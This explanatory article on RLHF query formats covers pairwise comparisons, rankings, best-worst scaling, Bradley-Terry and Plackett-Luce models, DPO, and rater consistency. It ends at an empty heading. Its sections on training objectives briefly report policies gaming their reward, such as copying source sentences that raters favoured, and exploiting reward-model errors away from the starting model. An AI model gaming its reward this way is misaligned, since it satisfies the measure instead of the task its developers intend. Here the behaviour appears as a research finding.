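# Query formats for human feedback on AI responses: pairwise, ranked and multi-option comparisons

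## How a rater's choice becomes a training objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it where no program can score an output. For example, nobody can specify in code what makes one explanation clearer than another, but most readers can pick the clearer of two. Early work applied RLHF to simulated robots and video games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF's modern form to two research groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring an agent's objective from qualitative judgements, such as a preference between two behaviours, instead of from numerical rewards.

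OpenAI researchers applied RLHF to language models in 2019 and to a general assistant, InstructGPT, in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on web text. Post-training also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

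The training objective is built from raters' answers to queries. A query consists of a prompt, one or more responses to it, and a question about them for a rater to answer. Its format (how many responses it shows and what kind of answer it accepts) limits what a developer can learn from the rater's work and determines which statistical model fits the answers.

### One prompt through the pipeline

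Suppose a user types "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?" A language model straight after its initial training may not answer, because it has only learned to continue text. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed a sentence about the US president in 2006 with the right name, then continued off topic with text about executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. So developers first fine-tune the model on good answers that people have written. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 13,000 prompts.

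The result is the starting model. Like any language model it is a policy, in the sense the word has in reinforcement learning: a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. Sampling from it four times might give these:

- A: three plain sentences. The green pigment breaks down, and yellow pigment that was there all along shows through.
- B: the same account at twice the length, with the names of the chemicals.
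- C: one short, correct sentence.
- D: a confident claim that frost burns the leaves.

A rater answers a query about some or all of these responses. The developer collects answers across many prompts and fits a reward model to them. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number, the reward. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train their reward model.

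Raters take no part in the last stage. The policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimization, or PPO) shifts the policy towards responses that score well. InstructGPT's third set of prompts, which contained roughly 31,000, had no human labels. A frozen copy of the starting model computes how probable each response was before tuning, and the training objective penalises the policy for drifting from that copy. Developers can then repeat the cycle by gathering new judgements on the tuned policy's responses.

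Whatever the raters' answers contain, intended or not, carries through to the trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained summarization policies on 60,000 human choices. The policies mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Raters preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts. The instructions had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

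### Five ways to ask

The four explanations of autumn leaves can go into quite different queries. Each response in a query is an option, and K is the number of options.

| Format | On the screen | Question | Possible record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | A and B | Which is better? | A over B |
| Single-best choice | A, B, C and D | Which is best? | A, chosen from A, B, C, D |
| Full ranking | A, B, C and D | What is the order from best to worst? | A, B, C, D |
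| Graded comparison | A and B | Which is better, and by how much? | A slightly better than B |
| Rating of one response | A alone | How good is this, from 1 to 5? | 4 for A |

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, a single-best choice among four responses has four, and a full ranking of four has 24. Formats with more options also save reading time. Ziegler and colleagues showed their raters four options so that understanding a prompt once would yield more than one comparison.

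Graded comparisons vary more than the table shows. *Lecture 8*, from Lambert's course on the subject of his book, shows a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces the rater to lean one way. Early on, Ziegler and colleagues tried asking people to rate single responses with absolute numbers, which seems the most direct way to get a reward. They found that people had trouble making fine quantitative distinctions consistently, and that comparisons did almost as well as absolute numbers in synthetic tests. They report this in a footnote without figures, so it explains why they chose comparisons but doesn't settle which format is better.

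None of these records includes the rater's reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements of many models. When asked who the president of South Africa was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second answer, possibly because it was correct, cautious or longer. A reward model has to infer the reason from thousands of other comparisons.

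### From choices to rewards

Even people who understand the task in the same way disagree about responses. When the researchers on the Ziegler project answered their own four-option queries on sentiment and Reddit summaries, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. So the statistical models treat an answer as a random draw, with probabilities that depend on hidden rewards.

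For pairwise comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the reward of response A to the prompt in question. Then

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives an equivalent form,

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. In words, the log-odds of preferring A to B equal the difference of their rewards. Equal rewards give a coin flip.

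Say 100 raters compare A with B, and 70 prefer A. Fitting by maximum likelihood means finding the reward gap g that makes these 100 answers most probable, or equivalently the g that minimizes

−70 ln σ(g) − 30 ln(1 − σ(g))

The minimum is where σ(g) equals 0.7, the observed share. The odds are then 7 to 3, so the gap is ln(7/3), about 0.85. A hundred votes give a fairly rough estimate, with a conventional 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.3.

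The model also predicts preferences between responses that nobody compared. If raters prefer A to B by 7 to 3 and B to C by 3 to 2, the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 7 to 2, or 78% of the time. This assumes that people's preferences are consistent in this way, which they may not be. The assumption is useful because it lets the model predict the result of every possible pairing from one number per response.

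Developers seldom ask a hundred raters the same question. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five raters each to measure agreement. A reward model learns how far apart to score two responses by generalizing over many different prompts. The training loss for a single comparison is −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). Liu and colleagues point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of text features, minimizing this loss is equivalent to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features.

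Single-best choices need an extension to K options, the logit choice model. Each option wins with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(A from A, B, C, D) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)) + exp(r(C)) + exp(r(D))]

This is the formula Ziegler and colleagues fitted to their four-option queries, and with two options it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of such choices among the remaining options. In our example, suppose the exponentials of the four rewards are in the ratio 14 : 6 : 4 : 1, which matches the 7 to 3 and 3 to 2 odds above. When raters see all four explanations, 56% pick A, 24% pick B, 16% pick C and 4% pick D.

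The ratio of A's share to B's is 56 to 24, which is 7 to 3 again. The ratio stays the same because the two probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels, along with the C and D terms in it. This constant-ratio property, in which the ratio of two options' choice probabilities does not depend on what else the query shows, is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The psychologist R. Duncan Luce built his theory of choice on it in 1959, and Liu and colleagues include his name when they call the pairwise model "Bradley-Terry-Luce". If IIA holds, a developer can fit rewards on four-option queries and use them to predict choices in two-option ones. Real choices can violate IIA, most obviously when two of the options are nearly the same.

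### What comparisons leave open

Adding 100 to the reward of every response to the leaves prompt changes none of the probabilities above, because each depends only on differences between rewards. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. Under these models, reward differences are identifiable from comparisons, but the overall level of reward is not.

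The missing constant can be different for every prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out that two reward functions imply the same preferences among responses if they differ only by some function of the prompt. So if an explanation of autumn leaves gets a reward of 3 and a poem written for a different prompt gets 2, this does not show that the explanation is better. Developers set the constant by convention. Ziegler and colleagues, for instance, rescaled their rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the starting model's responses.

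A convention still cannot supply the missing information about absolute quality. If all four explanations were bad but raters still split 70 to 30 between the first two, the fitted gap would be the same 0.85. Raters who score a single response are at least asked to judge its absolute quality, even if their judgments are unreliable.

### From rewards to a policy

The loose constant turns out to do no harm in the next step. Write π₀ for the starting model and π for the policy in training. The tuning stage looks for the policy that maximizes

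(average reward of π's responses) − β × KL(π, π₀)

The second term, weighted by β, penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y that the policy generates. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model would rarely produce.

Developers penalize the policy for moving away from the starting model because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments and was trained on responses similar to the starting model's. Its scores mean little for very different responses, and training the policy to raise those scores can lead it to exploit their errors. In the Ziegler experiments on the style of short story continuations, the penalty was also part of the task. Raters judged whether a passage was cheerful or vivid, and the penalty had to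 keep it coherent and on topic. Exploitation is less of a concern when a program checks the answers, and Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution, which takes only a few lines to find. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimizing the average of

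ln { π(y) / [π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)] }

The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one over all responses. Call its sum Z and divide by it. What remains to minimize is the KL divergence between π and that rescaled distribution, minus ln Z, which the policy cannot affect. A KL divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the best policy is

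π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Each response's new probability is its starting probability times the exponential of its reward over β, divided by a normalizing constant Z. Adding a constant to every reward on a prompt multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by Z. Z itself cancels in the ratio of A's probability to B's, so the new odds of A over B are the old odds times exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

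With the fitted gap of 0.85, the multiplier is 7/3 raised to the power 1/β. The table gives A's share of all A and B responses for two starting models, one that produces A and B equally often and one that produces B three times as often as A.

| β | Odds of A over B multiply by | A's share, from equal odds | A's share, from 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% | 34% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% | 44% |
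| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% | 64% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 99.98% | 99.94% |

When β = 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write A or B, the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly. Smaller values of β exaggerate the split, and when β is small enough the policy almost never writes B, even though 30 people in 100 chose it. In the last column, where β = 1, the policy writes B more often than A although most raters preferred A, because the starting model favored B. The final odds therefore depend on π₀ and β as well as on the raters' answers.

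Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values do not correspond directly to rows of the table, because rescaling the rewards to unit variance changes their unit. A training run also may not reach the optimum. In a test where the reward was known (a sentiment classifier's score), they could estimate the best attainable result. Their policies fell well short of it after two million sampled continuations, the amount used in their main experiments, but longer training closed most of the gap. The test also gives some idea of how well choices can replace the reward itself. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 choices from a simulated rater produced a policy nearly as good as training on the score directly, but that rater always picked the highest-scoring continuation, while the human raters were less consistent.

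### Skipping the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same optimum without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It runs the last formula backwards. If the best policy follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best policy:

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, far too many to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and both contain the same β ln Z, so it cancels. Replacing rewards with policy probabilities in the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss for a rater who preferred A to B:

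−ln σ( β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β ln(π(B)/π₀(B)) )

Every term in the loss can be computed from the policy and the frozen starting model. Training lowers the loss with ordinary gradient steps on a fixed set of comparisons, which raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

On the 70 to 30 split, the average of this loss is smallest when the quantity inside σ equals 0.85. The odds of A over B then grow by a factor of exp(0.85/β), which is the multiplier in the table, so the two routes produce the same policy in this idealized case. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, each class of equivalent reward functions has a policy that represents it, so DPO can express any preferences that a separate reward model could.

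The size of each gradient step depends on how badly the policy orders the pair. If the policy already favours A much more strongly than the starting model did, another vote for A changes little, while a pair in the wrong order gets close to full weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

DPO still relies on an assumption about how raters choose. The loss above uses the Bradley-Terry model and accepts pairs, but Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for full rankings that uses the Plackett-Luce model. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO was better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as good at summarization and single-turn dialogue. According to Lambert, models trained with DPO attracted little attention until a few months later, in the autumn of 2023, when developers discovered that DPO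 needed unusually low learning rates.

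## How the format changes what raters say

Bradley-Terry and its extensions treat the reward of a response as a fixed quantity, so a rating of A, a comparison of A with B and a ranking of all four explanations of autumn leaves all measure the same r(A) and should agree apart from noise. Researchers can check this by changing only the query for the same responses. Their experiments tend to be small, and several use paintings, single words or simulated robots instead of text from a language model.

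### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran such a check on 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. The two responses in each pair answered the same instruction. Thirteen crowdworkers rated the 1,000 responses one at a time on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 compared the pairs and could answer "equal". Four workers judged each item. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response rated 5 beat one rated 2.

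The converted ratings matched the comparisons only 40.6% of the time. The table gives the share of all cases in each combination.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: first better | Comparison: second better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Ratings: first higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Ratings: second higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

In most mismatches, one format produced a tie and the other produced a winner. The formats produced opposite winners in 14.2% of cases, and when both produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time. Ratings produced more ties (41% against 31%), probably because about 80% of the responses scored above the midpoint, which left little room to separate them.

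Much of the mismatch that Bansal and colleagues attribute to the format could be ordinary disagreement between people. Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. The researchers checked one worker's comparison against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. Scored the same way, the ratings in the table agree with the comparisons 63% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a majority of three is steadier than a single worker. Both are also low, since workers answering at random in the same overall proportions would score about 55%.

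GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model used as a rater in the same project, answered in both formats. Its ratings matched its comparisons in only 42% of about 42,000 pairs, so the formats can disagree even when the same rater uses both. Ties again account for most of the mismatches, and the preference reversed in only 9% of the pairs.

Ratings and comparisons seem to disagree mainly when the two responses are close. The responses were 1.58 points apart on average when human ratings and comparisons picked the same winner, and 1.28 points apart when they picked opposite winners. It is less clear whether the formats also draw attention to different qualities. According to the paper's abstract, people rated dense responses higher but favoured accuracy when they compared. But in the worked example, the workers who compared chose a response for its density, while those who rated marked it down for being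 dense.

### Which trained model looks better

Developers also use ratings and comparisons to test a finished model, and the format can change the result. Bansal and colleagues had too little human feedback to train reward models, so they used feedback from GPT-3.5-Turbo. They trained one reward model on 24,600 of its ratings and another on its 46,500 comparisons, leaving out those it had marked equal. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses to each of 553 new instructions. Crowdworkers judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model.

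Randomly chosen Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the human comparisons against DaVinci-003. The table shows how many percentage points higher the win rate was for each reward model's picks than for random responses, as measured in each format.

| Reward model trained on | Gain, judged by comparisons | Gain, judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Ratings | 5.3 | 5.0 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as effective as training on ratings when the models are evaluated by comparisons, but the two look about equally effective when the models are evaluated by ratings. Bansal and colleagues describe this as each evaluation format favouring the model trained in the same format, but the ratings results are weak support for that. With 553 instructions, the standard error of a win rate is about two points, so a difference of 0.7 points could easily be chance. Ratings may also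 be worse at telling the models apart. They produce more ties, and because a tie counts as half a win for each side, ties pull every win rate towards 50%.

The large gap in the comparisons column is a problem either way, because a developer who trains on comparisons and then tests with more comparisons would report a clear improvement that ratings of the same responses don't confirm.

### How steady one rater is

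Some of the disagreement between formats would appear even if one person answered the same query twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored facts about their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of model responses after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Their "slightly better" judgements were less consistent than their "much better" ones, and the researchers used only the latter to test models.

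Judgements of pictures seem more consistent. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), 15 annotators compared paintings, and when they saw a pair again, they made the same choice between 78% and 93% of the time, depending on the annotator.

Raters also change their ratings over time. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, asked crowdworkers to rate how positive or negative English words and short phrases are on a nine-point scale. The same workers rated 180 of the terms again, a few minutes to a few days later. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average, and changes were more common after longer gaps.

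The similar shares of unchanged answers for ratings (63%) and comparisons of model responses (68%) don't show that the two formats are about equally stable. A rater can change an answer on a nine-point scale in eight ways, most of them small, whereas a changed comparison usually means a reversed preference. Raw agreement between different people is also hard to compare across formats, because guessing alone produces twice as much agreement with two options as with four.

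### How long a query takes

When responses are long, raters spend most of their time reading. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) reported 419 seconds for a plain choice between two long responses to a deliberately hard prompt. Annotators who also marked the passages they liked and disliked needed 455 seconds, only 9% more. An extra question about text that a rater has already read therefore adds little time, but an extra option adds more because the rater has to read it first.

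Another experiment on pairs of model responses found larger differences. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), a two-way choice took 45.2 seconds and a five-point scale took 52.8. The paper's proposed format, which uses fuzzy-set theory to capture a rater's hesitation, took 38.1 seconds and produced the highest agreement between annotators. Its speed is odd, because raters have to give more information than in a two-way choice. Each format had its own group of five annotators, so a few fast readers in one group could account for the result.

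In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators judging paintings had median times of 12 to 46 seconds per rating and 21 to 28 seconds per comparison. Comparisons took about 108 of the project's 115 hours, mainly because there were so many of them. A collection of N paintings needs only N ratings but contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Language model developers mostly avoid this problem because they compare responses to the same prompt, and four responses make only six pairs.

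Having the same people rate and compare would remove the main weakness of the Bansal experiment, but would take more time per item. *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference* (2026) used this design for charts. Ten volunteers rated the two charts in a pair one at a time, then compared them side by side. They did this for 24 pairs and spent an average of 148 seconds on each.

### Several options on one screen

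Few experiments test longer lists as well as pairs and single ratings. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) did so with 360 participants in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They wrote the study in 2022, using summaries from a small language model of that period, and published it in October 2026.

Half the participants judged summaries of news articles and half judged colour adjustments to photographs. After each answer, an algorithm changed the settings of the summarizer or photo editor and produced new outputs. Participants could stop after a few rounds if they were satisfied, and otherwise continued for up to 20 rounds. The experiment therefore measured how well people could steer a system with each kind of query. This task is closer to a designer adjusting a tool than to a rater labelling data for a reward model.

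Thirty people per task used each of six interfaces:

- a slider to rate one output
- a choice between two outputs, with ties allowed
- a slider for each of several outputs
- a ranking of several outputs without ties
- a ranking with ties
- a hybrid, in which participants dropped several outputs into slots from "Terrible" to "Excellent", so that one answer recorded order, ties and distance

All six also had a way to answer "I don't know".

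In both tasks, people who compared two outputs needed fewer rounds than people who rated one. On the summaries, people who ranked several outputs needed about as many rounds as people who compared two. Rounds with several outputs took longer, though the time per output was about the same as with pairs. Ou and colleagues conclude that neither more sliders nor plain rankings significantly improved the optimization. They also found that participants ticked "I don't know" more often when the ranking allowed no ties. Some may have ticked it to mean that two outputs were equally good.

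The researchers recommend the hybrid and report that it outperformed every other interface in both tasks, but their regression table supports this only for photographs. On summaries, the quality that the algorithm inferred from people's answers was no higher with the hybrid than with either kind of ranking, and significantly lower than with pairs. The hybrid's only clear advantage on text was over the single slider, in participants' ratings of the outputs. Different algorithms also processed the answers from sliders and from rankings, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the interface.

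Participants' reported satisfaction with the summaries can't show which format people prefer, because the results are inconsistent. The averages, out of 100, are 57 for the single slider, 64 for pairs and 74 for rankings with ties, but a regression in the same paper puts rankings with ties at 59. The difference between sliders and pairs is reported as significant in a table and as not significant in the text.

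### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to get more information from each answer by letting people compare groups of short clips of simulated robots. The user selects two clusters of similar clips from a circular chart, watches them side by side and says which is closer to the desired behaviour. Software then turns the answer into pairwise preferences. Comparing a group of five with a group of three yields five pairs, enough for every clip to appear at least once. The researchers first tried using all 15 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

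Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used both this group tool and an ordinary pairwise one, for 21 minutes each, to teach a one-legged robot to move to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with the group tool. Measured against the task's true reward, 10.8% of the preferences from the group tool were wrong, compared with 12.8% from the pairwise tool. The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with the group tool and 648 with the pairwise tool, but with ten participants that difference was not statistically significant. Participants found the group tool more efficient and useful, but harder to use. The participant with the best score got it with the group tool but still described pairwise work as "less cognitively demanding".

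A larger simulation replaced the human with a program that knew the true rewards and made some errors. It covered six tasks with five training runs each, and compared three query types: pairs, groups that an algorithm selected, and groups that the program selected by exploring the chart as a user would.

| Simulated rater | Preferences produced, on average | Final reward relative to pairs | Normalized reward with equal numbers of preferences |
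|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 400 | – | 0.58 |
| Groups chosen by an algorithm | 1,209 | 41% higher, not significant | 0.00 |
| Groups chosen by exploring | 690 | 69% higher, significant | 0.92 |

In the last column, which removes the advantage of quantity, groups chosen by an algorithm did significantly worse than pairs, presumably because five preferences from one answer carry less information than five separate answers. Groups chosen by exploring scored higher than pairs, but not significantly (p = 0.08). Even that result may overstate the benefit of exploring, since the exploring program selected its groups by their true average rewards, which a person can only guess from the clips.

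The time savings probably don't carry over to language models, because a person can take in several short clips almost at once but has to read responses one after another. Kompatscher and colleagues say that their chart works best with fewer than 200 behaviours and would probably not scale to language model outputs.

In *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, Shi (2026) argues for changing the rater's screen and criticizes researchers for treating it as an implementation detail. One of Shi's examples is DxHF, an interface that splits two responses into separate factual claims and draws links between matching ones. The rater still makes an ordinary pairwise comparison at the end, so the statistical model doesn't have to change.

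### The best and the worst of four

Best-worst scaling is a compromise between a single-best choice and a full ranking. The rater sees several options, usually four, and picks only the best and the worst. Suppose a rater comparing the four explanations of autumn leaves picks A as best and D as worst. Then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown.

| Query with four options | Possible answers | Pairs settled, out of six |
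|---|---|---|
| Single-best choice | 4 | 3 |
| Best and worst | 12 | 5 |
| Full ranking | 24 | 6 |

The rater doesn't have to choose between the two middle options, which is often the hardest and least important decision. An option's score is usually the share of its appearances in which it was picked as best, minus the share in which it was picked as worst.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with ratings on 3,207 words and phrases, using about 64,000 answers in each format. To measure reliability, they split the answers at random into two halves, scored every term separately from each half and correlated the two sets of ranks. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was much wider for difficult items. For positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for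 ratings. Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many answers to reach the 0.95 that ratings reached with the full set.

That last figure counts a query about four terms as one answer, the same as a rating of a single term. Kiritchenko and Mohammad controlled for the number of answers but did not measure the mental effort behind them. *Baby Bear* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from other research that best-worst scaling takes about 4.5 times as long as assigning a category. If that held here, 30% of the answers would take 35% more time than the full set of ratings. This is only a rough check because the estimate comes from a different task, but comparing four long responses would surely take more effort than comparing four words.

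Han and colleagues ranked product reviews from positive to negative using repeated rounds of best-worst scaling, then looked for a cheaper method by testing simpler ones on 100 of the reviews, with ten answers each. Ratings from a plain slider and from a seven-point scale each had a correlation of 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. They then used sliders to rate 8,000 replies, most of them written by models, in short dialogues, but did not repeat the comparison of formats on those replies.

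People may find the worst option easier to identify than the best. *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025) measured agreement between two pairs of annotators with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.62 and 0.65 for the worst text of four, 0.56 and 0.51 for the best, and about 0.4 for both choices together. The researchers suspect that the difference between best and worst comes from their particular texts. A similar difference seems plausible for the autumn leaves example, where anyone who knows the subject will reject the claim about frost, but the choice between A and B is largely a matter of taste. Raters who pick only the best response make only the more debatable choice.

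*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, lists several projects that used best-worst scaling to evaluate machine-written text. It also mentions earlier work in which relative rankings worked best when combined with magnitude estimates, a combination that Ou and colleagues later used in their hybrid.

### Order and context effects

A rater's choice can also depend on where an option appears. Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time when they read carefully, but in one answer out of five they just pick the response on the left. If A is always on the left, it wins 76% of the time. If it is always on the right, it wins 56%. The fitted reward gap is then 1.15 in the first case and 0.24 in the second, compared with 0.85 if every answer were careful.

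Random placement is the standard remedy. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six annotators judged pairs of answers to coding prompts, and the researchers randomized the order in half of the assignments. Randomizing stops the bias from favouring either response, but it doesn't recover the answers that careful raters would have given. It turns the bias into noise, which makes the two responses look more alike than they are. With random placement, A wins 66% of the time in the example, and the gap comes out at 0.66.

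A developer can easily check whether response order affects an AI rater by asking it the same question in both orders. Bansal and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and recorded "equal" whenever its preference flipped with the order. They recorded 47% of its comparisons as equal, so order alone decided the answer in at most 47% of them.

The order of queries can matter too. A mediocre response may look good after three bad ones, and Han and colleagues mention such sequence effects as a known weakness of ratings. A slider's starting position can also pull the answer towards it.

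Context effects occur when adding an option changes the choice between the others. Consumer researchers documented two of them in the 1980s. In the decoy effect, an option gains support when people also see a clearly inferior version of it. For example, raters might see a fifth explanation of autumn leaves that is as long and technical as B but gets a chemical name wrong. B looks careful and thorough next to it, so some raters who would have chosen A may switch to B. In the compromise effect, an option gains support when it falls between two more extreme ones. A three-sentence answer may look too brief beside a long one, but about right when raters also see a one-sentence answer.

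Both effects violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). If a decoy moves the split between A and B from 70/30 to 60/40, the fitted gap falls from 0.85 to 0.41, although neither response has changed. A strong decoy can even raise B's share of all votes. A model can't reproduce that increase if it gives each option a value that doesn't depend on what else is shown, because adding an option to such a model never raises another option's share. This holds even if the values vary randomly.

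Pairwise comparisons avoid decoy effects within a query because there is no third option. None of the experiments on model text shows how large the effect is with longer lists. Bansal and colleagues showed at most two responses at a time. Ou and colleagues did vary the number of options, but their algorithm generated different summaries for each participant, so their data can't show whether adding a third summary changes the choice between the same two. Researchers could test this directly by showing every rater the same two responses and adding a third for a random half of them.

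## Fitting a reward model to rankings and single-best choices

A developer can fit a reward model to rankings in two ways. One is to fit the Plackett-Luce model, which gives a probability to the whole order. The other is to split each ranking into pairwise comparisons, called rank breaking, and fit the Bradley-Terry model to those. Both methods assume independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), but they give different estimates even when that assumption holds.

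### The probability of a ranking

Under Plackett-Luce, the rater picks the best of all the options, sets it aside, picks the best of the rest, and continues until one option is left. Each pick follows the logit choice model.

Take three responses, A, B and C, whose rewards have exponentials 4, 2 and 1. The rater picks A first with probability 4/(4 + 2 + 1), or 4/7. With A gone, the rater picks B over C with probability 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. C takes the last place with certainty. So

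P(A, B, C) = 4/7 × 2/3 × 1 = 8/21, or about 0.381

For a longer list, write y₁ for the option in first place, y₂ for the one in second place, and so on down to y_K. The pick at place k contributes the factor

exp(r(y_k)) / [exp(r(y_k)) + exp(r(y_{k+1})) + … + exp(r(y_K))]

and the probability of the ranking is the product of these factors. The training loss is the negative logarithm of that product, so each pick adds one term:

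ln[exp(r(y_k)) + … + exp(r(y_K))] − r(y_k)

The term for the last place is always zero. With two options, only one term remains, and it equals the Bradley-Terry loss. A single-best choice also has only one term, because the rater stopped after the first pick.

Each term raises the reward of the option picked and lowers the rewards of the others in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If an untrained reward model scores A, B and C equally, the gradient for the ranking A, B, C pushes A's reward up with weight 2/3 and C's down with weight 5/6. B is passed over in the first pick and chosen in the second, so its two pushes, −1/3 and +1/2, nearly cancel.

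### Pairs from one ranking are not independent

The ranking A, B, C implies three pairwise results: A beats B, A beats C and B beats C. Under Bradley-Terry with the same rewards, their probabilities are 2/3, 4/5 and 2/3. If three different raters each judged one pair, the probability of getting all three results would be the product, 0.356, which is less than the ranking's Plackett-Luce probability of 0.381. The table shows the same comparison for every possible ranking.

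| Ranking | Plackett-Luce probability | Product of its three pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.381 | 0.356 |
| A, C, B | 0.190 | 0.178 |
| B, A, C | 0.229 | 0.178 |
| B, C, A | 0.057 | 0.044 |
| C, A, B | 0.095 | 0.044 |
| C, B, A | 0.048 | 0.022 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.822 |

The products add up to less than one because separate comparisons can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Independent raters would produce a cycle 17.8% of the time, but a ranking can't contain one.

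Pairs from the same ranking are dependent even beyond the fact that they can't form a cycle. A beats C in 80% of all Plackett-Luce rankings, but in 86% of those where A beats B. This is because the Plackett-Luce model is equivalent to assuming that the rater perceives each reward with an independent random error from a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a longer right tail) and sorts the responses by perceived reward. A rater who overestimates A will tend to place it above both B and C. The three pairs in a ranking involve only three errors, one per response, whereas three separate pairwise queries would involve six.

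Pairs with no option in common share no errors, so they are independent. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) uses this to prove that rankings of K options can cut the number of queries an algorithm needs by a factor proportional to K, as long as K is fairly small. The proof relies on repeating options. To get four independent comparisons of A and B, the algorithm would show the rater four copies of each and ask for a ranking of all eight.

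Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that this benefit is an artifact of the model. A person who prefers A would surely rank all four copies of A above all four copies of B, which amounts to one vote. But under Plackett-Luce, if A and B are equally good, the chance that all the copies of one rank above all the copies of the other is only 1 in 35.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

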